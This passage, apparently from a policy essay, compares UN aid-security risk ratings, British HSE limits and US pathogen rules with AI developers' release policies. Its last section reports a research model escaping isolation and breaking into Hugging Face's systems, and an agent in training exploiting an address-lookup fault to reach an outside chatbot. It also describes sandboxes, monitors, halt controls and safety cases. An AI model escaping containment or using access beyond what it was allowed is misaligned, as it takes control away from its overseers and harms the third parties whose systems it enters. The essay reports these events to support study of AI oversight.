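Averaging the scores across all of the UN's goals also distorted the results. In Afghanistan, most of the PC2 ratings went to the UN's agriculture, development and population agencies, which the reviewers found counterintuitive. Agencies argued inventively that their projects served many goals, and their success depended partly on how forceful the people in the room were.

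When a result defied common sense, a good leader could have the group change the scores until the rating looked right. People told the reviewers that this worked well, but one of them still asked why a tool "has to be played with in order to deliver the right results". This worry is serious because a group could inflate a rating in the same way, and a third party reading the final spreadsheet couldn't tell which had happened.

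Inflated ratings and the failure to compare them with the danger probably reinforced each other. When nobody makes that comparison, a high rating has no downside for the agency that holds it and may protect a budget. Several people complained that colleagues were preoccupied with getting a PC1 or PC2 instead of looking for ways to make the work safer. Enforcing the comparison would not remove the temptation to inflate ratings, because a PC1 would then bring real permission to work in more dangerous places, and agencies would have a stronger reason to want it. The best protection on record against inflation is the peer review in Somalia, where colleagues with their own claims on the convoys turned down the mission's request.

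### Approvals that outsiders could not check

When risk is very high, the rules allow only PC1 work, and headquarters must approve it. As far as Haver and colleagues could tell, officials had obtained this approval for all known PC1 work at that level. Approvals were routine for Syria and Somalia. Most people thought the arrangement was appropriate, and some said it made work possible because the decision came from someone senior enough to make it.

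UNDSS told the reviewers that its head had recently approved activities of "extreme" criticality in Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan, though none of those countries had any PC1 activities. The word "extreme" came from the 2009 acceptable-risk guidelines, which used four verbal grades and let each agency grade its own work. The framework had since replaced those grades with joint ratings. UNDSS had kept the old words, partly because the guidelines were still its latest approved policy and partly because it thought senior officials would not understand "PC1" on a form they were asked to sign.

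The reviewers could not rule out that the teams in those countries had confirmed the work as PC1 in some other way, but thought it unlikely. The reviewers also learned that at least one agency in Syria had carried out work at very high risk based on its own rating, which the joint assessment had not supported.

The approved work may still have been important. Agencies in Afghanistan had been avoiding the PC1 label, so the joint list may have left out work that deserved it. But an agency had called its own work vital and a senior official had signed the approval, without colleagues from other organisations judging the claim.

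The World Food Programme (WFP) had a more basic problem with its records, because its headquarters security division had no systematic way of documenting decisions to authorise operations that exposed people to high security risk. The division's director was responsible for these decisions. Internal auditors reviewing field security for the year to May 2014 tested the division's work and drew on 17 country offices and three regional bureaux (WFP, 2014). Without systematic records, they could not verify that the division had properly assessed and authorised every such operation.

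A year later, an auditor could not tell whether the director had considered a case carefully, considered it carelessly, or never received it. The auditors also found that the director could advise managers on security but was not responsible for making them comply, and that managers sometimes did not follow the advice. The committee that approved new projects could do so without seeing a security review.

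WFP's auditors rated all eleven observations as medium risk and graded field security "partially satisfactory" overall. The security division agreed to start documenting its authorisations by the end of 2014. It also agreed to consider how to review or reconfirm them for projects that face high risk throughout, since the conditions that justified an initial approval can change. The audit covered security management and did not test whether anyone had rated the importance of the work correctly.

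### The 2016 revision and later audits

Haver and colleagues warned that programme criticality could die what one interviewee called "a slow unassisted death". They considered making it less ambitious, for example by making it optional or letting each agency rate its own work. They decided against making it optional because they expected training and awareness to disappear, and against self-rating because it would undo the shared judgement central to the reform. They recommended stronger support and a firmer place in the security rules. The 2016 framework took up several of their points.

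| Fault in 2014 | What the 2016 framework does |
|---|---|
| No step compares importance with danger | Adds the comparison as step 8, for every area where the work takes place |
| Officials doubt that the framework is binding | Makes clear that it is mandatory where danger is high or worse |
| Teams do not know how long ratings last or when to redo them | Limits ratings to 12 months and requires a new assessment when priorities or programme conditions change |
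| Agencies have no clear way to appeal | Sends disputes to the steering group |
| Averaging penalises work that serves only one goal | Keeps the average |

The second change addressed a doubt that the reviewers had heard from UNDSS and the departments that run missions. Some people there thought the UN had approved the framework only as a trial, and suggested that it would have more authority if the Secretary-General's Policy Committee backed it. The UN Chief Executives Board notes that the 2016 text has that backing.

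The revision could do less about inflation, because changing the UN's form does not remove an agency's fear of losing funding. A new step also cannot supply danger ratings that security staff have not produced or updated. The new policy on security risk management was meant to address that.

There is little public evidence on how well the new rules work. Flores Callejas and Cazeau (2016) reviewed security across the UN for the Joint Inspection Unit, its external oversight body. *Safety and Security in the United Nations System*, their report, mentions programme criticality as one of several efforts to change how managers think about security, but none of its eight recommendations concerns the ratings. They presented the findings of their visits to eight countries by June 2015, before the revised framework existed, so those visits could not have tested it.

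They thought the main problem was applying and enforcing the security policies that the UN already had. In South Sudan, some UN compounds had walls and guarded gates, while others in the same threat area had chain-link fences with large holes. In Haiti, only about 40 per cent of the staff concerned complied with the rules for securing their homes. Guards in Juba and in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that managers often intimidated them into making exceptions to the identity checks. An organisation that struggles to make its managers comply with identity checks will probably also struggle to make them stop a valued programme on the basis of a table.

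The most detailed recent evidence comes from WFP's *Internal Audit of Security in Field Offices* (2024), which covers 2023. The auditors visited Mali, Burkina Faso and Myanmar, studied documents from Haiti, and analysed data from across the agency. They found that WFP's security arrangements were generally in place and working, but gave an overall grade of "major improvement needed". They made seven observations, three of which led to high-priority actions. Like the 2014 audit, this one dealt with security management and did not assess the rating method. The two audits used different grading scales and examined different questions, so their overall grades do not show that security at WFP had become worse.

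Several findings still matter for the comparison. The documents that assess danger in each area were long, repetitive and unclear about what threatened WFP. Staff did not update them consistently, and a few times UNDSS published them so late that decision-makers had to rely on outdated information and recommendations. A country team could therefore follow step 8 exactly and still compare the importance of its work with the danger of several months earlier.

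WFP's auditors also found that the UN's joint decision-making was too slow for some of the places where the agency worked. WFP often goes to more remote and exposed areas than other UN organisations, and it sometimes had to wait for decisions on relocating or evacuating staff and their families. Staff also recorded security incidents late, up to a quarter of them between 10 and 30 days after they happened and another 13 per cent after more than a month.

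One finding closely resembles the unused ratings of 2014. WFP's security division sends experts to check whether field offices follow the security rules, and in 2023 it adopted a method for deciding which offices to visit first. The method used the date of the last visit, the complexity of the operation and the number of recommendations still open, but left out the UN's existing rating of how dangerous each office's area was.

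The documents have not kept pace with the rules. In 2024 the auditors described the UN's process for managing security risk as last updated in 2009, although Flores Callejas and Cazeau had reported that a new version, with its own policy and manual, launched in December 2015.

The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) audits peacekeeping and political missions, so it is well placed to check whether they use the ratings. *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026) reports 56 audits and 10 evaluations for 2025. Its findings on how missions carry out their mandates cover matters such as human rights monitoring, prisons and disarmament, but none concerns programme criticality. The closest comes from an audit of the mission in South Sudan, which found that the mission had helped aid workers reach people safely and on time by providing patrols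 and escorts and by clearing explosives. This finding is evidence about protection on the road, but not about whether the purpose of each journey justified the danger that remained.

Some of the most relevant material is not public. OIOS has withheld its 2025 audit of camp security in the Central African Republic, and the two inspectors put the specific findings from their field visits in a confidential letter to UNDSS. The secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of a camp's weak points would help anyone planning to attack it. But it also means that the lack of published findings on programme criticality is weak evidence of whether the method is working.

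A more recent review, covering the UN's whole security management system, may also have looked at this question. The UN's High-Level Committee on Management received its findings in 2025. The proposals included regional hubs and pooled resources, according to the Chief Executives Board (CEB, 2025). Both could help with the shortages of staff and equipment that WFP's auditors described, though neither would by itself make a team compare its ratings with the danger.

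### Whether the method helped

Users mostly thought well of programme criticality. In the 2014 survey, 70 per cent of respondents said it had contributed "very much" or "somewhat" to the UN's ability to stay in dangerous places and deliver aid there. Security staff were more enthusiastic than programme staff and senior managers. About two-thirds of all respondents said it had led to more consideration of other ways to deliver aid, although most of those chose "somewhat".

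These answers are hard to reconcile with the unused ratings, and many of the people interviewed could not easily name a decision that the method had influenced. Haver and colleagues explain this by saying that the method had helped more as an idea than as a tool. The workshops made people ask why they were in the country and what was worth risking a colleague's life for. They also brought security and programme staff into the same conversation. In Syria this led to ideas for protective measures that agencies could share, and in Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo it prompted agencies to ask for better security assessments. An organisation could get these benefits from a good debate without completing the spreadsheet.

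The exercise also sometimes increased competition between agencies, especially where they had to share limited security resources or where past exercises had led to staff cuts. People resented hearing that their work was less critical than a colleague's, and the reviewers heard that this was delaying necessary security decisions in some countries. Staff were supposed to be free to refuse a dangerous posting without penalty, and some agencies told them so clearly, but in others a refusal was likely to harm a person's career.

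The best example of a practical benefit comes from Mogadishu, where attackers struck the UN's common compound in June 2013. Agencies with no plan for continuing their work had to pull their staff back to Nairobi. Others had arranged alternative offices and housing, linked to their importance ratings, and could continue their critical programmes. The ratings may have helped these agencies decide in advance which work to protect, but the agencies could not have continued that work without the spare buildings. Haver and colleagues give no figures for how much more aid the better-prepared agencies delivered.

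Neither the 2014 review nor the two WFP audits measured whether programme criticality had reduced deaths or increased the amount of aid delivered. The reviewers did try to judge how much it had helped the UN stay in dangerous places, and concluded that the wider security reforms since 2009 had mattered much more. In South Sudan, people gave more credit to the extra staff the UN had sent for the emergency.

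Casualty figures cannot show whether the framework worked. Flores Callejas and Cazeau reproduce the Secretary-General's figures for UN civilian staff killed by violence: 5 in 2010, 26 in 2011, 19 in 2012, 18 in 2013, 15 in 2014 and 23 in 2015. The UN first approved the framework in October 2011, but neither the lower totals of the next three years nor the rise in 2015 is good evidence of its effect. The figures cover the whole world, including many countries that never used the framework, and one large attack can determine a year's total. The Canal Hotel bomb alone killed about as many people as the 2015 total.

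The figures also don't show how many staff were in danger, for how long, or what they were doing. If programme criticality succeeded, deaths could fall because fewer staff faced danger for minor work, or rise because more were reaching besieged towns. WFP reports that deaths among its staff rose in 2023, largely because of active conflict, while the total number of security incidents stayed about the same as in the two previous years. The rise in deaths may reflect more violent surroundings, greater exposure or worse decisions, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

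A useful study would have to compare places that used the ratings with similar places that did not, counting the days staff spent in each dangerous area, the harm they suffered there and the number of people they reached. The number of people reached is as important as the risk to staff, because keeping UN staff in a country does not guarantee that anyone receives aid. The reviewers spoke to several heads of non-governmental organisations in Afghanistan, who thought programme criticality was a good idea in principle but could not immediately see what difference it would make. They said the UN "only stays, it doesn't deliver" there. Partner organisations carried out the vast majority of its projects, and UN staff visited them infrequently.

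## Whose danger is counted

Programme criticality leaves out the danger to partner organisations' staff, because the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination applies it only to work that needs UN personnel on site.

The UN employs its staff, briefs them, pays for their protection and can order them to leave, so it has to answer for what happens to them. Partners are independent and make their own decisions, so this boundary is sensible. But it also lets an activity comply with the rules simply because someone else takes on the danger.

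### How danger moves to partners

Suppose a UN team checks food deliveries in a town where the risk is very high. The checks are PC2 work, which is not allowed at that level of risk, so the UN pays a local organisation to do them instead. The activity then comes off the UN's list, and nobody has to weigh its importance against the danger to the people doing it.

Say the UN team made 100 trips a year in armoured cars, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal attack on each trip, or an average of 0.1 fatal attacks a year. The local organisation then takes over the trips in ordinary cars, and the chance rises to one in 400, or 0.25 fatal attacks a year. The total danger has more than doubled, although UN staff no longer face any of it.

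Local staff may instead face less danger, because they know the men at the checkpoints and attract less attention than a UN convoy. If their chance of a fatal attack is one in 5,000, handing over the work makes the trips safer. The UN's method gives the same answer whether the handover raises or lowers the danger.

The World Food Programme counts security incidents involving partners and contractors working on its programmes, but its auditors found in 2024 that its framework for coordinating security with local partners was unclear.

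Violence killed 350 aid workers in 2025, the second-highest toll on record. Another 322 were wounded and 235 kidnapped. These figures come from the Aid Worker Security Database, which Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report* (2026) summarises. Gaza accounted for 186 of the deaths and Sudan for 71. Violence had killed another 82 aid workers in 2026 by 19 August, according to the UN humanitarian office's statement in allAfrica's *World Humanitarian Day 2026* (2026).

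The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation that works in Gaza and Sudan, reports that 349 of the 350 dead were national staff, meaning people working in their own countries. In an earlier UN count, reported in The Star's *Over 300 humanitarian workers killed in 2025, marking second deadliest year* (2025), the share was 98 per cent of at least 320 deaths by the end of November. That would leave about six international staff rather than one, so the two counts probably classified some people differently.

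These figures are weak evidence that the UN's rules moved danger to partners. Most aid workers are national staff, so they would make up most of the deaths even if everyone faced the same risk. A worker's nationality also doesn't show who employs them. A Sudanese nutritionist who works for UNICEF is both national staff and UN personnel, so the framework counts the danger to her. To tell whether danger moved, researchers would need to sort the deaths by employer and know how many people each employer had in dangerous areas before and after UN staff pulled back.

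There is better reason to worry about whether partners can afford to work safely. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report 2025* (2025) describes aid organisations cutting security posts and communications after losing funding, and having to choose between accepting more danger and abandoning communities. Abby Stoddard, its lead author, also worked on the 2014 review of programme criticality. She expected the resulting risks to fall overwhelmingly on local and national organisations (Eco-Business' *Aid worker deaths hit record high, but 2025 could be worse*). If she is right, the organisations that take over the UN's most dangerous work are losing the means to do it safely.

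The UN could close the gap by rating the danger to whoever will do the work, regardless of employer. Some partners would reasonably object that the UN should not decide what danger their staff may accept. The UN could still tell them what it knows about the road and pay for the armoured car.

### How non-governmental organisations set their own limits

The UN's permission table does not bind non-governmental organisations (NGOs), so each decides for itself how much danger is too much. GISF, the Global Interagency Security Forum, through which aid organisations share security advice, offers a template for staff who are about to travel. They go through a list of threats, such as crossfire, landmines and carjacking, and note how, when and where they would be vulnerable to each. They grade its probability and impact, multiply the two to get a level of risk, and write down how to prevent the event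 and how to respond if it happens. The template then gives a scale of acceptability:

| Level of risk | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Acceptable in all situations |
| Low | Acceptable under standard operating procedures |
| Medium | May be unacceptable in some circumstances |
| High | Unacceptable in most circumstances |
| Critical | Unacceptable in all but the most exceptional circumstances |

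The scale has no rating for importance. Importance can enter only through the word "circumstances", which the template leaves undefined. One manager might consider a measles outbreak exceptional, another might consider a donor's visit exceptional, and both could claim to be following the scale. An organisation that adopts the scale should therefore write down in advance what counts as exceptional.

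The template also has no risk ceiling. It allows exceptions even at the critical level, where security measures have "little or no effect". The UN's table allows no exceptions at its highest level.

GISF's definitions of impact cover harm to the organisation's own staff, equipment and programmes. They don't include harm to a driver from a hired firm or to the villagers who gather around the vehicle. An NGO that relied on these definitions could pass danger to a smaller organisation, just as the UN can. But the template is only a starting point, and an organisation can add these people when it completes it.

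A staff member's right to refuse is a different kind of limit, because it belongs to the person in danger. A nurse who thinks a road is too dangerous can stay behind even if her manager has rated the trip as acceptable. This right protects her only if she can bear the consequences of refusing. Haver and colleagues found that refusing a posting was likely to damage a person's career in some UN agencies. Refusing may be harder still for a local employee whose relatives depend on the salary.

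### People who never agreed to the danger

Even so, aid workers know their work is dangerous, get paid for it and can, at least in principle, say no. Most people hurt by a misused AI model would have none of these protections. If a gang uses the flaw-finding model to lock a hospital's records, the patients whose operations are cancelled never agreed to the model's release and may never have heard of the company that made it.

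This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the UN's table. The table is defensible partly because the people in danger took the job. Without their agreement, a high importance rating becomes a reason to endanger some people for the benefit of others.

One reply is that the public also gains from the model. If the company withholds it, some patients will suffer from break-ins the model could have prevented, and they never agreed to the company's caution either.

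The reply is a good one, but it depends on who gains. Suppose there are 1,000 hospitals, of which 600 have security staff who can use the model and 400 do not. The following figures are invented:

| | Break-ins a year without release | Break-ins a year after public release |
|---|---|---|
| 600 hospitals with security staff | 30 (5% of them) | 12 (2%) |
| 400 hospitals without | 20 (5%) | 32 (8%) |
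| All hospitals | 50 | 44 |

The release prevents six break-ins a year overall, so a company that looked only at the total would go ahead. But that would put patients at the 400 hospitals without security staff in more danger to make patients elsewhere safer. If the company withheld the model, patients at the other 600 hospitals could object that releasing it might have prevented 18 break-ins, so neither choice has everyone's consent.

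The people exposed to a danger therefore can't each have a veto over it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates danger from work, gives the example of electricity in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Electricity kills some people every year, but it saves many more by powering lights, heating, life-support machines and the like. If everyone exposed to the danger had to agree to it, there would be no electricity supply.

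The two groups of patients may still not have equally strong complaints. Patients harmed after a release could say that the company gave the gang a tool, while those harmed because the model was withheld could say only that the company failed to give the technicians one. Many people think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to protect them. The difference matters less if the gang can already get an equally good tool elsewhere, because releasing the model would then add little danger and withholding it would mostly handicap the defenders.

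The consent argument still shows that the decision must take into account who bears the danger as well as the total. It also gives the company a reason to look for a release that helps the 600 hospitals without harming the 400, such as lending the model to vetted technicians. It also raises the question of who can accept danger on behalf of people who can't be asked individually. Companies that expect to profit from a release are poorly placed to do so.

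### Britain's limits for workers and the public

The British limits came from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk" and recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable levels of danger. HSE did so for nuclear power stations and later set out a general approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

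HSE describes three ways to decide how much protection people should get. The equity-based approach gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, whatever the benefits of the activity. The utility-based approach compares what a precaution costs with the harm it prevents. The technology-based approach requires the best controls available.

HSE found faults in all of them when used alone. Fixed rights can push officials towards unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on the danger to any one person, and insisting on the best technology could oblige a furniture factory to be as clean as one that makes medicines. HSE therefore combines them, using three regions of risk:

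| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and about 1 in a million | The activity may continue if its operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it |
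| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Regulators usually ask for nothing more, unless a further precaution is reasonably practicable |

The benefits of an activity can justify its danger in the tolerable region, but normally not above it. The ceiling for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers, and HSE describes members of the public as having the risk "imposed on them". An AI company would need this distinction between workers and the public, but programme criticality lacks it because the UN's table has one set of limits for one group of people.

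HSE presents the figures as guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the protection therefore comes from the duty to keep reducing risks that are already below the limit. Even when the average risk is very low, some people can be treated unfairly. Domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, but HSE took firm enforcement action because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

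A limit on each person's risk also does not limit the total number of deaths. If 2,000 people live near a chemical plant, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for each person amounts to one death every five years on average. The same limit would permit 6,000 deaths a year in a country of 60 million. A model that anyone can download could endanger at least 60 million people, so a company could meet the British limit for individuals while causing a national disaster.

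Under HSE's separate test for large accidents, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. An accident that killed exactly 50 people at that frequency would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year, a twentieth of what the individual limit allows among the plant's 2,000 neighbours. The test is much stricter about deaths that happen all at once, unlike the UN's method of multiplying likelihood by impact.

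The figure comes from studies of the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the studies, and after improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining danger just tolerable. Elected politicians who did not own the plants had accepted the danger on behalf of the residents, who had not each agreed to it.

HSE warns that this test applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may be wrong even for the risk of a dam bursting. Using the same number for AI would be a mistake. The numerical limits that researchers have proposed for AI need their own justification, and estimates of the danger must be good enough to compare with those limits.

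### American rules on dangerous pathogens

Research that makes a virus more dangerous is a closer parallel to releasing a model. It may help scientists prepare for an outbreak, but an accident could harm people with no connection to the laboratory. Until recently, the US government dealt with this mainly by weighing benefits against risks. COGR, an association of research institutions, noted that the government's 2024 policy required a risk-benefit assessment.

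On 20 July 2026 the stricter *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced it. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could have serious consequences for society and has at least a substantial risk of making a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. Its premise is that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks.

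Research that only might have such a result can still get funding. The scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the same institution assess the risks and benefits and write a plan for preventing the dangerous outcome. A single national review body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Members of both groups must have no conflicts of interest. If the work later appears to fall into the banned category, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

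On paper, then, benefits can count in favor of research that might turn out to be dangerous, but they cannot justify research that clearly is. But a footnote to the definition calls for weighing a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. If reviewers use that footnote to decide whether a project is banned, the ban also depends on weighing benefits against risks.

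The policy also excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. Without a cut-off like this, reviewers would have to examine almost everything. But a very unlikely pandemic could have a higher expected death toll than a likely accident confined to one laboratory. The UN's table has a similar weakness.

Both sides of the argument over the policy appeal to the public's interests. When the White House ordered new restrictions in May 2025, Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that the research might accidentally cause a pandemic and that the public could now refuse the risk (Reason (2025)). Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) replied to the 2026 policy that banning research into detecting and treating disease is also a risk, and that he would rather spend money on safer facilities and training (CIDRAP's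 *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

Consent cannot settle this, because the public bears a danger whether or not the research goes ahead. The answer depends on how likely an accident is and how many illnesses the research would prevent, and the policy leaves those estimates to each project's reviewers. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive depending on how officials apply it (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

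According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, potentially dangerous research stays on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. The government had 90 days from the policy's release, until 18 October, to create the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. As of early December, it is unclear whether either is in place.

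The policy largely exempts work done only on computers. Scientists may use software to design new forms of biological agents without breaking the ban, unless the project involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the agent. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI, but the policy does not require a company to get the review body's approval before releasing a model that could help with such designs.

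### Counting outsiders in an AI release

A company could combine parts of the British and American systems with the UN's comparison. This combination is a new construction, not an existing practice or a published proposal. The company would list each group that the release might hurt and record whether its members agreed to the danger, whether they stand to gain, and how much danger they would face if the company withheld the model. It would set a risk ceiling for outsiders that no importance rating could raise, and a separate limit on large disasters. Within those limits, it would compare the importance rating with the danger to the worst-affected group instead of the average danger.

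In the hospital example, the company would have to justify the rise from 5 to 8 per cent at the 400 hospitals without security staff, even though the total number of break-ins falls. The rise would not automatically rule out the release, because that would let a small group block a very large benefit. But the company would have to show that the danger stayed under the ceiling, and that no narrower release could keep most of the benefit without increasing the danger to those hospitals.

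## How AI developers decide on release now

The largest AI developers have written policies for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. These policies grade danger in some detail, but none grades how much good a release would do. Most base the decision only on the danger and the safeguards. Anthropic also considers whether the benefits justify the risks, but its policy gives no method for deciding that.

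### The policies and their answers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out its own policy for the most serious risks in its *Preparedness Framework*, whose latest published version dates from April 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties. The older document is due for replacement, as OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds, and it explained in *Path to Astra* why its Astra model had become the first to reach the highest threshold for cyberattacks.

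Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 and may have revised it since. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, included Meta's framework among twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta (2025 text) |
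|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | The calendar: a report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | A planned move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release | The first external release of a new frontier model | Development of a new frontier model |
| What are the grades of danger? | Four capability thresholds, then a written assessment of the risk left after safeguards | High and Critical thresholds, plus three tiers in the legal framework | Tracked and critical capability levels | Moderate, high and critical risk |
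| Does benefit enter? | Yes, in a written explanation with no stated method | No rating or rule | No rating or rule | As a reason for building AI, with no rule |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from an internal group and oversight by a board committee | Internal governance bodies | A leadership team |
| What if safeguards fall short? | Anthropic would consider a delay, but commits to one only in some cases that depend on competitors | No release until they are sufficient | Google DeepMind may hold back release or development | No release at high risk, and an end to development at critical risk |

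The companies use similar terms to mean different things. Meta calls a risk "critical" when safeguards cannot remove the danger in the planned release, and it then stops development. OpenAI calls a model "critical" based on what it can do before safeguards are added, so the company can still release such a model if its safeguards are strong enough.

A good written policy also doesn't guarantee good practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside grading of AI companies, ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

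### From training to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's process is the easiest to follow from beginning to end because the company described it in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed news account. OpenAI had tightened its rules after one of its research models escaped isolation in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The process now has three stages: research, staff use and release. Before each move to a wider stage, a model must pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards.

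If OpenAI were developing the flaw-finding model, staff would train and test it offline during the research stage, because OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. A sandbox would limit the files, tools and networks the model could reach. A virtual machine would separate its work from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary would cut off the whole cluster of computers. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through these barriers, and it monitors all of its frontier models' output.

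On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before it stopped. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

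The company also wants a *safety case* for each major training run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and aircraft use them. A safety case for lending the flaw-finder to hospital technicians might claim that the loan will not make a serious attack on a hospital significantly more likely. That claim would depend on others, for example that a criminal could not easily pass the identity checks, that the monitor would notice an attack in progress, and that nobody could steal the weights. Each would need its own evidence, and a reviewer who found the identity checks weak could see which part of the argument had failed.

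OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI is still writing the full framework, so the safety case for training is partly a proposal, but the company already conducts reviews between stages. If the evidence falls short, it may stop training or hold back a release, according to 日本時事新聞.

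Anthropic already publishes arguments in this form. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, the case that its models will not cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes rests on eight main claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that the company's defences are "somewhat likely" to stop the harm if such misalignment exists. Suppose the first phrase means a 1 per cent chance and the second a 60 per cent chance. The chance that the misalignment exists and gets past the defences is then

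0.01 × 0.40 = 0.4 per cent.

If the phrases mean 5 per cent and 55 per cent, the result is 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25 per cent, more than five times as high. These percentages are invented, but both sets are consistent with the phrases. A reader can therefore check how the claims fit together without learning how much danger Anthropic has accepted.

Before release, OpenAI also has to grade the danger under its legal framework, which has three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources, or helps with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model substantially strengthens a small group, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. The flaw-finder would be in Tier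 2 if it could automate attacks on ordinary hospital networks but still needed an expert's help against the best defences.

OpenAI chooses test scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, then considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model. It treats the test results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This practice errs toward caution, whereas the UN's officials had an incentive to understate danger, but it works only as long as the people running the tests are free to admit doubt.

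If the flaw-finder passed its first review, staff could use it for real work. OpenAI considers this step much more dangerous, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI therefore first tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and how easy it is to monitor. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave, and installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version would have.

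Staff use can reveal problems that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks that failed in ways existing tests had not covered. The company paused staff access, built new tests and monitoring from the failures, and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that this middle stage is useful, but it also shows that OpenAI gave staff the model without knowing about these faults.

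The review before public release adds tests, including automated attempts to defeat the safeguards. For its most capable models, OpenAI brings in outside testers and rechecks the alerts from staff use. It publishes the results in a document called a system card. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could make that reasoning fail. For the flaw-finder, one such change might be the discovery of a reliable way around its filters.

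At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. After release, AI agents and human investigators look for users misusing the model, sometimes by combining evidence from several accounts. OpenAI's published process doesn't require anyone to rate what the release would achieve.

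### Where danger alone decides

OpenAI's legal framework has a clear rule for a model that is still too dangerous. The company will not deploy it unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. The difference from the UN's method is easy to write down:

OpenAI: release only if danger ≤ acceptable risk

UN: go ahead only if danger ≤ acceptable risk *for work of that importance*

OpenAI's version sets the same limit however beneficial the model would be. The rule is less restrictive than the UN's old phase system because an AI company can often add safeguards until the model is under the limit, so it tends to delay releases rather than prevent them.

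But safeguards can also remove the benefit. Suppose technicians send the flaw-finder 900 useful requests a day, criminals send it 100, and the company has decided to accept up to 10 criminal requests getting through. A crude filter that refuses every request to find a flaw would block all 1,000. A better filter might let through 5 criminal requests and refuse only 45 useful ones. Both filters meet the limit, so a rule that considers only danger gives the company no reason to prefer the better one. The release would pass its review with the crude filter even though the hospitals would gain nothing.

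OpenAI offers stronger abilities to users it has vetted than it offers other users, through a programme called Daybreak for people who defend computer systems and another called Rosalind for life scientists. The company presents these programmes as a way to keep attackers out. But it could have withheld the stronger abilities from everyone, so it must also have judged that the defenders' and scientists' work was worth some extra danger.

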